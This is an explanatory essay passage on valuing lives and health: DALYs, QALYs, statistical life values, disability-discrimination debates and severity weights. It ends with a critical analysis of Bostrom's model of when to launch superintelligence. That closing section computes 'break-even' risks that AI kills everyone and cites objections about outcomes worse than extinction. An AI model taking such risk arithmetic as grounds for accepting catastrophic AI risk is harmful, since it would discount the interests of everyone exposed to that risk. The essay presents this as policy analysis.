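As with the woman saved from flu, a rescue averts far fewer DALYs than the 28 that a death adds. Each ill person saved here would live another 15 years at a disability weight of about 0.4, which adds about 6 DALYs. They would then die at 75, when the reference table still gives them 15 years, which adds 15 more. Each rescue therefore averts 28 − 15 − 6 = 7 DALYs, or 7,000 in all, while rescuing the 500 healthy people averts nearly 9,000. The ranking of the two hazards reverses when DALYs are used to measure the benefit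 of preventing deaths instead of the burden of deaths, so a reader has to check which calculation produced a published number.

Dutch figures for 2020 show a similar gap. *The estimated disease burden of acute COVID-19 in the Netherlands in 2020* gives 286,100 DALYs, almost all from deaths, while Wouterse and colleagues estimated that 61,032 QALYs were lost through deaths. The studies may not have counted the same deaths, but most of the nearly fivefold gap probably arises because the DALY estimate uses a reference life table and doesn't adjust for existing illness.

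Even a simple count of excess deaths can be too low when the victims are frail. People who die early in an epidemic can't die later, so fewer deaths should be expected in the following years. If statisticians don't lower their forecast, they underestimate the excess deaths in later waves. Hughes and colleagues made this correction for people over 65 in England and raised the estimate of excess deaths between March 2020 and December 2022 from about 115,000 to about 174,000.

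### What a year is worth in money

To compare deaths with costs, a regulator can give every death the same value, called the value of a statistical life (VSL), or it can use a value of a statistical life-year. The value of a life-year is normally the VSL divided by the years an average person has left, after discounting later years. The OECD's *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment* notes that analysts often assume this value is constant, so a year at 85 is worth as much as a year at 25. With this method, a year in pain is also worth as much as a year in good health.

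A constant value per life and a constant value per year can't both be right. The UK Treasury's 2018 guidance valued preventing one death at £1.6 million in 2010 prices, and a life-year and a QALY at £60,000 each (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2020, *A scoping study on the valuation of risks to life and health*). The values for a death and a life-year agree only for someone with about 27 years left to live. For anyone with less time left, valuing the death gives a higher figure than valuing the years lost.

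With those figures and no discounting, preventing the 1,000 deaths among ill people is worth £1.6 billion counted by lives, £900 million by life-years and £540 million by QALYs. Preventing the 500 deaths among healthy people is worth £800 million, £750 million and £675 million by the same measures. The Treasury let departments choose between the measures, so a road-safety team and a health team could put very different values on saving the same person.

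*Estimating the monetary value of the deaths prevented* (2020), an analysis of Britain's first Covid lockdown, put the benefit at about £355 billion if each death avoided was given full value, and £100 billion if the people saved had eight years left on average.

The £60,000 figure is itself poorly supported. Chilton and colleagues trace the British values for a death and a QALY to a very small survey in the 1990s, and found published estimates for a life-year ranging from £216 to £230,113. They recommended a new survey to derive all three values from the same people's answers, using the kind of linked questions that Nielsen and colleagues have since proposed.

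A single value per year also seems to fit people's preferences poorly. The OECD notes that theory and surveys suggest older people value each remaining year more highly than younger adults do, and warns that constant values can lead to conflicting advice when a policy mainly affects the very young or the very old. Its own review concentrates on the VSL and leaves out studies that valued life-years directly, because converting their results would have required further assumptions.

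### The senior discount

American regulators have disagreed over whether to value older people's deaths less. In 2002 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) analysed Clear Skies, President George W. Bush's plan to cut pollution from power plants. Alongside its main estimate of the benefits, it gave an alternative that valued a death at $3.7 million for people under 70 and $2.3 million for people 70 and over. The 37% reduction came from an earlier British survey of what people would pay for safety.

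Groups representing older people joined environmental campaigners in attacking the "senior death discount". Cleaner air mostly saves older people, so the discount made pollution controls look less worthwhile. In May 2003 the head of the EPA, Christine Todd Whitman, said the agency would stop using it, and the White House budget office told other agencies not to use it either. The budget office advised agencies that valued life-years to consider a higher value per year for older people.

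The 37% discount was small compared with the one implied by a constant value per life-year, under which a 75-year-old with 12 years left would count for 70% less than a 40-year-old with 40 years left. It was only somewhat larger than the drop with age in the surveys by Alberini and colleagues, so as an estimate of what people would pay it was a little high but not absurd. The objection that prevailed was that a government should not use such a number at all.

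### What the EPA does now

The EPA no longer puts a money value on the deaths avoided by reducing fine particles and ozone, the two pollutants behind most of the deaths in its earlier analyses. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) reports that the agency announced this in January 2026, in the analysis for a rule on combustion turbines. The agency said its past methods had given the public "false precision and confidence". It will still estimate the amount of pollution, and says it will return to money values once it trusts the modelling. The same analysis still gives a dollar figure for industry, about $22.6 million a year, according to Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*.

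The EPA told Carrier Management (2026) that leaving out a money value is different from ignoring people's health. That is true, and officials can still read a description of the harm. But costs in dollars are hard to weigh against benefits in words, and a rule that saves lives can look like a pure loss. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a rebuttal from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, makes this complaint and adds that regulators have always had to deal with uncertainty. Giving a range of values would address the worry about false precision better than giving no value.

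Frailty would have been a weak reason for leaving out the benefits. Under President Biden, the EPA estimated that its proposed rule on fine particles would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths by 2032 and bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent, according to Newsday. Even if every victim had only 9 QALYs left, and an analyst therefore cut the benefits to a quarter of what they would be for people with 36, the rule would still have brought up to about $19 in health benefits for every dollar spent.

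## Is it fair to count the survival of a sick or disabled person for less?

Two 40-year-olds will soon die without an operation, and the hospital can operate on only one. Either would live another 20 years after the operation, one in full health and the other still paralysed, as before, with a quality weight of 0.6. Saving the healthy patient adds 20 QALYs and saving the paralysed patient adds 12, so a hospital that maximises QALYs will always choose the healthy one.

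People who live with a disability often rate their lives higher than the public does. But even with a weight of 0.8, the count would be 20 against 16 and the hospital would make the same choice, so better measurement can't settle whether that choice is fair.

### Double jeopardy

In *QALYfying the value of life* (1987), the philosopher John Harris called counting a disabled person's survival for less "double jeopardy". Someone who is paralysed has already suffered one misfortune. If they also need treatment to stay alive, the paralysis counts against them, and they suffer a worse one. In Harris's words, "along come QALYs and finish her off". He thought choosing patients by their quality of life was as unjustified as choosing them by race or gender.

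Harris wanted each life to count for one, so that doctors would save as many lives as possible, not as many life-years. He thought saving lives should usually come before improving them. If money ran short, he thought the state should take it from other budgets, such as defence, before letting anyone die. The extra money might pay for more kidney dialysis, but it wouldn't produce enough donor hearts.

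Alan Williams, who had promoted the QALY in Britain, replied in the same issue. He defended the rule that a QALY counts the same whoever gets it, and held that a treatment should go ahead unless it prevents a greater improvement for someone else. On this view, the hospital is choosing the larger of two benefits, not treating the paralysed patient as a less important person.

The blog post *Are QALYs Discriminatory?* (2009) sides with Williams and gives a case that is hard for Harris. If each life counts for one, postponing the deaths of two 90-year-olds by a month is better than saving a teenager who would live for decades. Harris accepted that a few extra hours or days may not be worth having, but most people would want an extra month. The case is only about length of life, though, so someone could agree that the teenager should come first and still refuse to count the paralysed patient's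 20 years for less than the healthy patient's 20. Most proposals for replacing QALYs take this middle position.

### One person's trade, and a choice between two people

Harris did not object to a doctor using QALYs to choose between treatments for one patient. If a paralysed patient accepts a risk of death for an operation that might cure the paralysis, the person who might die is the same person who might walk again.

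When two people compete for one treatment, nobody makes that trade, because one of them gets the 20 years and the other gets nothing. Harris gives the example of six patients who would each gain a year from treatment, and a seventh, George, who would gain seven years at five times the cost of treating one of the others. George's treatment gives more QALYs for the money. Each of the six would rather have seven years than one, but that doesn't mean they must agree to die so that George can have seven.

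How researchers measure quality weights also supports this distinction. In a time trade-off, the paralysed patient might say that 12 healthy years would be as good as 20 paralysed ones. That answer compares two lives the patient could have. It doesn't show how the patient's loss from dying compares with anyone else's. Researchers set full health at 1 for everybody because they need a common scale, but a person can accept that scale for their own decisions and reject it for choosing whose life to save.

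Rejecting it leaves the hospital without a rule, though, and it still has to choose someone.

### Not knowing which patient you are

In 1995, Peter Singer and three colleagues tried to derive a rule for everyone from one person's preferences. They used the veil of ignorance, which the philosopher John Rawls had used to work out principles of justice. In their version, a person chooses the rule without knowing which patient they will turn out to be. According to *QALYs and the original position*, a set of Pomona College course notes, they argued that a self-interested person would want the hospital to save whoever had most to gain from living. They also pointed out that QALYs often favour people in poor health when a treatment improves quality of life, because those patients have more room for improvement.

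The lecturer at Pomona adds a calculation, which works like this for the two 40-year-olds. Behind the veil you have a 50% chance of being either patient. If the hospital maximises QALYs, your expected gain is

(0.5 × 20) + (0.5 × 0) = 10 QALYs

If it tosses a coin, you have a 25% chance of being the healthy patient and winning, and a 25% chance of being the paralysed patient and winning:

(0.25 × 20) + (0.25 × 12) = 8 QALYs

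Harris replied that everyone has an equal interest in going on living, so a person behind the veil has no reason to prefer either patient. He also thought the method proved little, since people behind a veil might choose something unjust, such as slavery. And he argued that a random choice makes everyone eligible for survival, whereas the QALY rule makes only half eligible. McKie, Kuhse and colleagues correctly answered, in *Another peep behind the veil*, that a 100% chance of a 50% chance is still only a 50% chance. You have the same chance of surviving under either rule, and under the QALY rule you are always healthy if you survive.

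Another weakness of the calculation is that it looks only at the next 20 years. Suppose the paralysed patient has been paralysed since birth and has had 24 QALYs by the age of 40, while the other patient has had 40. If the hospital saves the healthy patient, the two whole lives come to 60 and 24 QALYs. If it saves the paralysed patient, they come to 40 and 36. The total is higher in the first case (84 against 76), but someone anxious to avoid the worst life would choose the second. As Harris noted, Rawls thought people behind the veil would choose the rule with the best worst outcome. So the veil supports QALYs only if the person behind it is willing to risk a worse life for the highest average.

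### If survival counts in full, what is a cure worth?

The Norwegian economist Erik Nord and others proposed leaving out the quality weight when a treatment saves a life, provided that the patient thinks their life is worth living. Saving either 40-year-old then counts as 20 healthy years. But suppose a more expensive operation would save the paralysed patient and also cure the paralysis. That would count as 20 healthy years too, so a health service would seem to have no reason to pay more for it, although the cure would matter enormously to the patient.

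A cure would still count on its own. For a paralysed person who would live 20 years anyway, it adds 20 × 0.4 = 8 QALYs. But if survival is already worth the full 20, there is no room left on the scale for those 8. (Patients who have adapted to an illness raised the same problem.)

The best-known attempt to apply Nord's idea comes from the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American organisation that assesses whether drugs are worth their prices. Campbell, Whittington and Pearson (2023), in *An Alternative Measure of Health for Value Assessment*, describe its method, the equal value of life years:

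gain = (years lived either way × rise in quality weight) + (added years × 0.851)

The weight of 0.851 is the average quality weight in a survey of 1,134 American adults. Campbell and colleagues preferred it to Nord's weight of 1 because it is closer to how the public values extra years. In their example, a treatment lengthens a patient's life from 7 years to 9 and raises the patient's quality weight from 0.5 to 0.7. The gain is (7 × 0.2) + (2 × 0.851) = 3.1 on ICER's measure, compared with 2.8 QALYs.

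Two other methods are meant to avoid the dilemma. Health years in total counts every added year as 1, then adds the improvement in quality over all the years the patient lives. Generalised risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness, or GRACE, compares each year with the patient's health before the illness. If value rises in proportion to the quality weight, a year at 0.6 counts as 0.6/0.6 = 1 for someone who was already paralysed, and a year after a cure counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

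Each method gives the following credit for 20 years of life:

| Method | Paralysed patient survives, still paralysed | Paralysed person who would live anyway is cured | Paralysed patient survives and is cured | Healthy patient survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QALYs | 12 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
| Equal value of life years | 17 | 8 | 17 | 17 |
| Health years in total | 20 | 8 | 28 | 20 |
| GRACE | 20 | 13.3 | 33.3 | 20 |

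ICER's method treats the two patients equally, but it gives an operation that saves a patient and cures the paralysis the same 17 as one that only saves the patient. It also gives different totals for the same result. If one drug saves the patient and another cures the paralysis a week later, the total is 17 + 8 = 25, but if a single drug does both, the total is 17. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish between treatments that differ only in the quality of the added years.

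Health years in total and GRACE do assign value to the cure, and their figures add up in this example. But they assign more value to saving and curing the paralysed patient than to saving the healthy one, even though both would have 20 healthy years ahead. That is hard to defend as a measure of how much health the treatment produces, though someone might welcome it as compensation for the years already spent paralysed.

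Lakdawalla and Doctor (2024), in *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*, favour GRACE because it starts from a theory of what people would pay for. Under one common assumption about attitudes to risk, permanent disability makes no difference to the value of extending life, since people in poor health would pay more for the same gain. They accept that GRACE doesn't avoid discrimination in every case. One exception is close to Harris's original example of an accident victim who would survive with paraplegia. GRACE compares a patient's future with their health before the illness or injury. If the same accident threatens the patient's life and paralyses them, the baseline is 1, and the 20 years count as 12 again.

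### The cost of any other rule

In *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, Beckstead and Ord argue that the problem is more general than any of these formulas. They imagine two otherwise healthy 20-year-olds, Alice and Beth, who have a fatal disease, and there are only enough resources to treat one of them. Treatment would give Alice 45 years, but she would be blind. Beth could have either 60 years blind or 35 years with her sight, and after careful thought she strongly prefers the 35.

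Suppose the doctor compares the options in pairs. Living 60 more years blind would benefit Beth more than living 45 more years blind would benefit Alice, so Beth should come first. Beth would rather have 35 years with sight than 60 without, and the choice affects nobody else, so she should get the 35 years. But the doctor is then giving Beth 35 years instead of giving Alice 45 only because Alice would be blind, which is the discrimination everyone wanted to avoid. If the doctor switches to Alice, the first comparison puts Beth ahead again.

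A rule must therefore sometimes prefer a smaller benefit, override a patient's wishes for no gain, count a disability against someone, or rank the options in a circle. Beckstead and Ord show how odd the results of a circular ranking can be. A doctor is about to treat Beth with the drug that preserves her sight when the vial of the other drug, which Beth didn't want, breaks. The doctor must now treat Alice instead. Choosing by lottery doesn't solve the problem, because the same conflict arises over how large a chance each patient should get.

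Harris could avoid the problem by refusing to compare 60 years with 45. If each life counts equally, Alice and Beth should have equal chances however long they would live. That is consistent, but it brings back the problem of the 90-year-olds and the teenager. Anyone who thinks length of life matters has to accept one of the other unwelcome conclusions. Beckstead and Ord think counting the disability is probably no worse than the rest, though their argument doesn't show that it is fair.

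In rare cases, ICER's method gives a higher score to whichever of two treatments is not already in use. Campbell and colleagues compare treatment A, which gives 20 years at a quality weight of 0.9, with treatment B, which gives 22.4 years at 0.8. If A is already in use, B scores slightly higher on equal value of life years (18.04 against 18). If B is already in use, A scores higher (18 against 17.92), because A adds no years and the method reverts to ordinary QALYs. Campbell and colleagues recommend reporting both equal value of life years and QALYs, and relying more on discussion when they disagree.

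*Logical Inconsistencies in the Health Years in Total* tested these methods on a choice between three treatments and advised decision makers to avoid them. A reply, *Logical Inconsistencies With Expected Utility Theory May Align Better With Patient Preferences*, objects to judging a measure by one rule of choice theory. People often break such rules in their own decisions, but a public agency has to explain its decision to the patient who loses out. The arrival of a third drug on the market is a poor explanation if nobody was going to use that drug.

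### Extra weight for severe illness

Several European countries use QALYs but pay more for each one when the illness is severe. They measure severity by how much health patients lose under existing treatment. The absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs a patient loses compared with other people of the same age, and the proportional shortfall is the share lost of the QALYs the patient would otherwise have had left.

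In 2022 NICE introduced a severity weight based on how many QALYs a patient loses to an illness (the absolute shortfall) and what share of their remaining QALYs that is (the proportional shortfall). QALYs count 1.2 times if the absolute shortfall is at least 12 or the proportional shortfall at least 85%, and 1.7 times if they are at least 18 or 95%, whichever gives the higher weight. NICE discounts future years before calculating the shortfall, so an average 40-year-old has only about 19 QALYs left. If an illness leaves this person with 6, the absolute shortfall is 13 and the 1.2 weight applies. An 80-year-old with about 5 QALYs left can never lose 12, but if an illness takes away 4.4 of them, the proportional shortfall is 88% and the 1.2 weight also applies.

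Norway uses the absolute shortfall. A group appointed by its government proposed in 2015 that the weight should rise in six steps from 1 to 3. The Netherlands uses the proportional shortfall, with a maximum price per QALY of €20,000, €50,000 or €80,000 depending on severity. Swedish officials judge how severe the illness is without a formula and accept a higher cost per QALY for worse ones. American assessors at ICER (2025) calculate both shortfalls for a committee to consider, without using them as multipliers.

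None of this helps the paralysed 40-year-old who needs the operation. Both patients would lose all their remaining QALYs without it, so both get NICE's top weight. The count goes from 20 against 12 to 34 against 20.4, which leaves the ratio unchanged. NICE also wouldn't give extra weight to a cure for lifelong paralysis in someone who could expect a normal lifespan, because at a quality weight of 0.6 they would have about 13 discounted QALYs without the cure, a shortfall of only 6.

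Severity weights address a different complaint, that a small gain matters more for someone who is very ill than for someone who is nearly well. They also depend on the quality weights that critics distrust. *It's hard to say anything definitive about what severity really is* points out that when analysts measure severity in QALYs, people who don't have a condition are deciding how severe it is.

### Age and a fair innings

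Harris also objected that QALYs favour the young, who usually have more years to gain. Many people think it is right to favour the young, and not only because they have more years ahead. On the fair innings view, everyone has a claim to a normal span of life, so a person who dies at 30 has lost out in a way that a person who dies at 85 has not.

Alan Williams took up this argument in 1997 and measured a fair innings in QALYs. This can favour disabled people. The patient paralysed since birth would reach only 36 QALYs even with the operation, far below the English average of about 68, so the fair innings argument gives this patient the stronger claim. A patient who became paralysed last month has already had nearly 40, so the argument would strengthen their claim much less. A hospital would have to ask how long each patient had been disabled, which would be intrusive and would probably also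 seem unfair.

The argument about age has problems too. *Healthcare Priorities* objects that reaching old age doesn't guarantee that someone has had the things that make a life complete, or a chance at them. Defenders can reply that any system makes mistakes, and that age is a reasonably good guide for a government planning services for millions of people. It is a much worse guide for a doctor choosing between two patients, because the doctor can find out something about their lives.

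### What the law allows

American law has moved furthest against QALYs. Federal officials rejected Oregon's plan to set priorities for its public health insurance in the early 1990s because it discriminated against disabled people. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 stopped Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what to cover.

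The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 allows Medicare to negotiate the prices of some drugs. Lakdawalla and Doctor quote its restriction that officials may not use evidence in a way that treats extending the life of someone "elderly, disabled, or terminally ill" as worth less than extending the life of someone who isn't. This rules out the count of 20 against 12, but it doesn't obviously rule out quality weights for treatments that improve health without extending life.

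It is less clear whether the equal value of life years method is legal. Medicare's 2023 guidance listed it as a method to check against the law, according to the Partnership to Improve Patient Care, an advocacy group that opposes QALYs. The group objects that the method still gives less credit to treatments for people with fewer years to gain, including older people. A strict reading of the law might support this objection, but any measure that counts years has the same effect.

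In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services extended the principle beyond Medicare. Its rule on disability discrimination covers organisations that receive federal health funding, such as hospitals and state insurance programmes. They may not deny care, or offer it on worse terms, by using a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of a disability. The rule doesn't name the QALY, so whether it allows a particular use of the QALY depends on how the organisation applies it.

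Some members of Congress want a complete ban on QALYs in federal health programmes. Pink Sheet's *QALY Bill Clears House* reported that the House of Representatives passed a bill in February 2024 against using QALYs or any "similar measure" in these programmes, with the parties on opposite sides. It never became law. The *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* would do much the same and also cover state programmes that receive federal money. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on 10 June 2025, and the bill tracker Congress Docket showed no further action a year later.

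A ban might not keep QALYs from influencing American drug prices. In early 2026 the Trump administration was proposing to link some of Medicare's drug prices to those in 19 other countries. According to an OHE report cited by the Partnership to Improve Patient Care, 18 of those countries use QALYs when they decide what drugs are worth.

ICER is a private body, so it can choose what to publish. Its *2023 Value Assessment Framework* uses the equal value life year as the usual measure, with a benchmark of $100,000 to $150,000 for each one gained. ICER still reports QALYs, partly because they may sometimes be closer to what severely ill patients want when they have to trade length of life against quality. *Beyond QALYs* found that all 52 ICER reports from 2019 to 2025 that included cost-effectiveness ratios gave a cost per QALY, and 40 gave a cost per equal value life year.

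Across 32 comparisons involving 11 drugs, Campbell and colleagues found that the new measure raised the estimated gain in about two-thirds and never lowered it, with an average increase of 16%. They calculate that a limit of $84,000 per equal value life year would be about as strict as $100,000 per QALY. ICER kept the same dollar limits, so treating patients more equally may mean that insurers pay more for the same drugs.

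English courts have been more willing to accept rationing. In 1995 the Court of Appeal heard the case of Jaymee Bowen, a child with leukaemia whose health authority had refused to pay for a second bone marrow transplant. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* recounts that Sir Thomas Bingham ruled against her father on the ground that authorities must spend a limited budget to "the maximum advantage of the maximum number of patients".

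For many years NICE usually accepted treatments that cost no more than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025, as part of a drug-pricing deal with the United States, the British government announced a planned increase to £25,000 to £35,000 from 2026. At £35,000 and the top severity weight, the operation would be worth up to £1.19 million for the healthy 40-year-old and £714,000 for the paralysed one, before discounting. If it cost £100,000 and there were enough surgeons, both would get it. The difference in quality-of-life weights would matter only if the price fell between those two limits, as it can for expensive drugs that extend the lives of people with a disabling disease.

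## What follows when the possible gain is centuries of healthy life?

The treatments so far have added a few decades of life at most. In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the same arithmetic to a gain of more than a thousand years. He asks when the world should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Such AI might kill everyone, but it might also cure diseases and reverse ageing.

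Bostrom compares the choice to heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die within months. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds they gain many years in better health. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette, because people who decline to play roulette are safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day.

The paper takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom's earlier work, by contrast, treated the loss of all future generations as a central reason to prevent extinction. He leaves their interests to possible later work.

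### A break-even risk of 97%

In the model, everyone has the same constant chance of dying each year, so life expectancy is 1 divided by the death rate. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, which implies a death rate of 2.5% a year. Bostrom assumes that if the launch succeeds, everyone's death rate will fall to that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

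Launching at once and never launching give the same expected QALYs when the risk that everyone dies is

break-even risk = 1 − (quality before × death rate after) / (quality after × death rate before)

This is the general formula for a treatment that either succeeds or kills, written with death rates instead of years. If quality stays the same, the break-even risk is 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. Bostrom also works out a case in which success brings only 60 years.

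| Quality of life after success | 1,400 years left | 60 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 97.1% | 33.3% |
| Twice as good | 98.6% | 66.7% |
| Ten times as good | 99.7% | 93.3% |

Better quality makes a large difference in the last column and almost none in the one before it. Going from 40 years to 1,400 already multiplies a person's QALYs by 35, so a 1 in 35 chance of success is enough. Doubling the quality reduces the necessary chance to 1 in 70, a drop of only about 1.4 percentage points.

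### Discounting and caution

Both results depend on counting a year in the distant future as fully as next year. At a discount rate of 3%, a year a century from now counts for about a twentieth of a year today. The 1,400 years then shrink to about 33 present years, and the 40 years to about 18. (Forty certain years came to about 23, but length of life is uncertain in this model.)

Bostrom also allows for caution, using a risk-aversion parameter of 0.26. This is the exponent of 0.74 from the Barcelona experiment in another form, since 1 − 0.26 = 0.74. It makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40, instead of 35 times. His formulas give these break-even risks:

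| | All years count equally | Discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Same quality | 97% | 44% |
| Quality doubles | 99% | 72% |
| Same quality, risk averse | 93% | 35% |
| Quality doubles, risk averse | 96% | 61% |

Discounting matters far more than risk aversion, and once it has shrunk the gain in years, quality of life matters again. The first column applies to anyone who rejects discounting. The exponent is also poorly supported here, because it comes from choices about decades of life, and nobody knows whether the same curve describes how people value centuries.

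Irving (2026), in the TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. At that risk, launching beats never launching in every row of the first column, but with discounting it wins only if quality of life doubles.

### Launching now or later

Never launching is not the only alternative. The world could wait while safety research lowers the risk, although people would go on dying in the meantime. Bostrom's formula for the highest risk at which it is best to launch at once can be rearranged as

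launch-now risk = break-even risk × d / (d + s)

Here d is the yearly death rate, plus the discount rate if there is one, and s is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Suppose each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk, so s is about 0.105. Without discounting, the launch-now risk is 97% × 0.025/0.130, or about 19%. If the risk today is 50%, the best plan is to wait 9.4 years, until the risk has fallen to 19%.

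The fraction d / (d + s) doesn't depend on quality of life. The break-even risk can't exceed 100%, so the launch-now risk can't exceed 19.2%, however good life after a launch might be. At a 3% discount rate, the limit is 34%, and the launch-now risk is 15% if quality stays the same, 25% if it doubles and 32% if it rises tenfold.

Discounting can therefore lengthen or shorten the best wait. It makes distant centuries count for less, which favours waiting, but it also makes people impatient for a better life. If life after success were ten times as good and the risk were 50%, the best wait would be about 9 years without discounting and about 4 with it.

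If the risk starts at 50%, and the model includes discounting, doubled quality of life and risk aversion, the optimal wait is 8.4 years. Launching at that point still carries a 20.6% chance that everyone dies.

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he recommends moving quickly until that system exists, then pausing before releasing it widely. In one scenario, the system is ready now and launching it immediately carries a 50% risk. The best pause is 1.3 years, and the risk at launch would still be about 26%. These figures use illustrative rates of progress rather than measured ones.

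### Who should accept more risk

Bostrom writes that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally want an earlier launch than comfortable people. They have less to lose if it fails, and the old and sick may not live long enough to benefit from a later one.

We can test both reasons on the four people from the micromort table at the start. Suppose success would give each of them 1,400 years in full health, and safety work again removes a tenth of the risk each year. The last two columns show the highest risk at which each person should want to launch now.

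| Years left | Quality weight | All years count equally | Discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9 | 19% | 17% |
| 15 | 0.9 | 38% | 34% |
| 40 | 0.6 | 19% | 23% |
| 15 | 0.6 | 39% | 39% |

Having fewer years left doubles or nearly doubles the acceptable risk in every case. Poor quality of life makes almost no difference without discounting and a moderate difference with it. So the argument is strong for people who are close to death and fairly weak for people who are merely unhappy, unless they care much less about the distant future than the near future.

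The model also leaves out a large difference in death rates among healthy people. A constant death rate of 2.5% implies that 22% of people die during a ten-year delay. For healthy 20-year-olds in a rich country, the figure is about 1%. Their chance of dying in each year of waiting is 0.07%, so if all years count equally, they have reason to wait whenever the risk from a launch is above about 1%.

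Bostrom adds that the best date moves earlier still if a society gives extra weight to the worst off. He answers the objection that the old have already had their share of life by arguing that old age seems unappealing mainly because of illness and loneliness, which success would remove. He cites Tsevat's study of hospital patients over 80. Those patients valued their lives highly, which also weakens part of his case, since such people have a good deal to lose.

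### Children and the human future

Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where several commenters attacked its moral starting point. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things QALYs leave out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, asked what a politician would say if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. Almost any politician would call it a catastrophe, yet nobody in the model would lose any QALYs.

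Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but thinks its implications are worth working out. He accepts that love for children and grandchildren favours a later launch, but says love for parents and grandparents favours an earlier one, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. This reply works for relatives who are alive now, but not for unborn grandchildren, because the model gives them no weight.

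He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. Another reader cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the plainest way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Both points are evidence that people care less about the future than about themselves, but not that they are indifferent to it.

A little concern for future generations is enough to change the answer. One reader reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety work removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best launch date moved from 8 months away to 11 years away. People alive today could still expect to live about 1,000 years, and the risk that everyone dies would fall from about 19% to about 6%.

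An earlier model by Binder (2021), which Bostrom cites, starts from humanity's survival instead of each person's. It sets the risk of launching against the background risk that humanity goes extinct for some other reason. If e is that background risk per year, the highest acceptable risk is

e / (e + s)

This is Bostrom's limiting fraction with the extinction rate in place of the individual death rate. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year and the same safety progress as before, the acceptable risk is about 1%, compared with 19% for people who think only of their own survival. If the background risk were 1% a year, the acceptable risk would be about 9%. Binder also warned that sharing safety techniques could backfire. If a technique cut the risk from 30% to 15%, a self-interested government might launch when humanity as a whole should still wait.

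This objection applies to QALYs as well as to the person-affecting view. A person-affecting view determines whose interests count, and a living person's interests might include a wish for humanity to continue. QALYs leave out that wish because they measure only a person's own years and health. Someone could therefore accept that only existing people count and still reject the paper's figures.

### Ninety-seven deaths in a hundred

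In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his formulas could also stand for the expected share of people who die. One reader noted that the formulas then treat a 97% chance that everyone dies as no worse than a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. The reader argued that most people would find the second option monstrous, and that the first is even worse for anyone who cares about the future, because in the second the surviving 3% could have descendants.

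Bostrom answered that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that killing people may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the numbers are the same. A lottery that gives everyone equal chances still leaves some people dead and others with centuries to live, which matters to people who object to unequal outcomes.

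These are good reasons to treat the two deals differently, but the model includes none of them. The formula adds up expected QALYs and ignores who gets them, as a hospital does when it maximises QALYs. The reader's example therefore counts against using that sum to choose for a whole population, but it doesn't show that a person would be wrong to use the sum for a decision about their own life.

### Failures worse than extinction

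The model assigns a value of zero to all the time after a failed launch. Another commenter, cousin_it, thought some failures would be worse, for example if the people who controlled the AI kept everyone else in permanent servitude. One reader replied that nobody would need human servants once machines did everything better. Others doubted that cruelty needs an economic motive.

QALYs can represent such outcomes with negative weights, but the break-even risk of failure then depends on how low the weights can go. If half of all failures led to 1,400 years at a weight of −1, the lowest that EuroQol's newer interviews allow, that risk would fall from 97% to about 65%. At a weight of −10, it would be about 16%. The limit of −1 comes from the design of the interviews, so it isn't evidence about which weight to use. This problem would remain if we also counted future generations.

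### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom compares superintelligence with a world in which people have about 40 years left. If ordinary medicine could slow ageing, fewer people would die during the wait and the best launch date would be later. He tests this by assuming that death rates fall to 0.07% a year as soon as the system is ready. In the scenario with a 50% risk, the best pause then grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%.

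One reader complained that the paper gives no probability for such a breakthrough, although it works through eight scenarios for safety progress. The complaint is fair, because the argument depends heavily on the 40-year baseline. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait. He says it has been slow so far but hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Neither QALYs nor the person-affecting view can settle this dispute, because it is about medicine.

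### Consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the focus on living people and to the focus on their well-being instead of their preferences. He predicts that most people would think it crazy to be asked what risk of an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000.

Such refusals would be hard to explain by how people value years. Someone who is indifferent at a risk p of death values the long life at 1/(1 − p) times their current life. A person who refuses even a 1% risk, and thinks only of their own lifespan, must therefore value a thousand years at no more than about 1.01 times an ordinary life. Some people may feel that way, but more of those who refuse probably care about what happens to everyone else or don't believe they would get the thousand years.

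Häggström also accuses Bostrom of making a bold claim while preparing to fall back on a modest one. Bostrom's paper says that its analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, but its abstract makes the surgery comparison without conditions.

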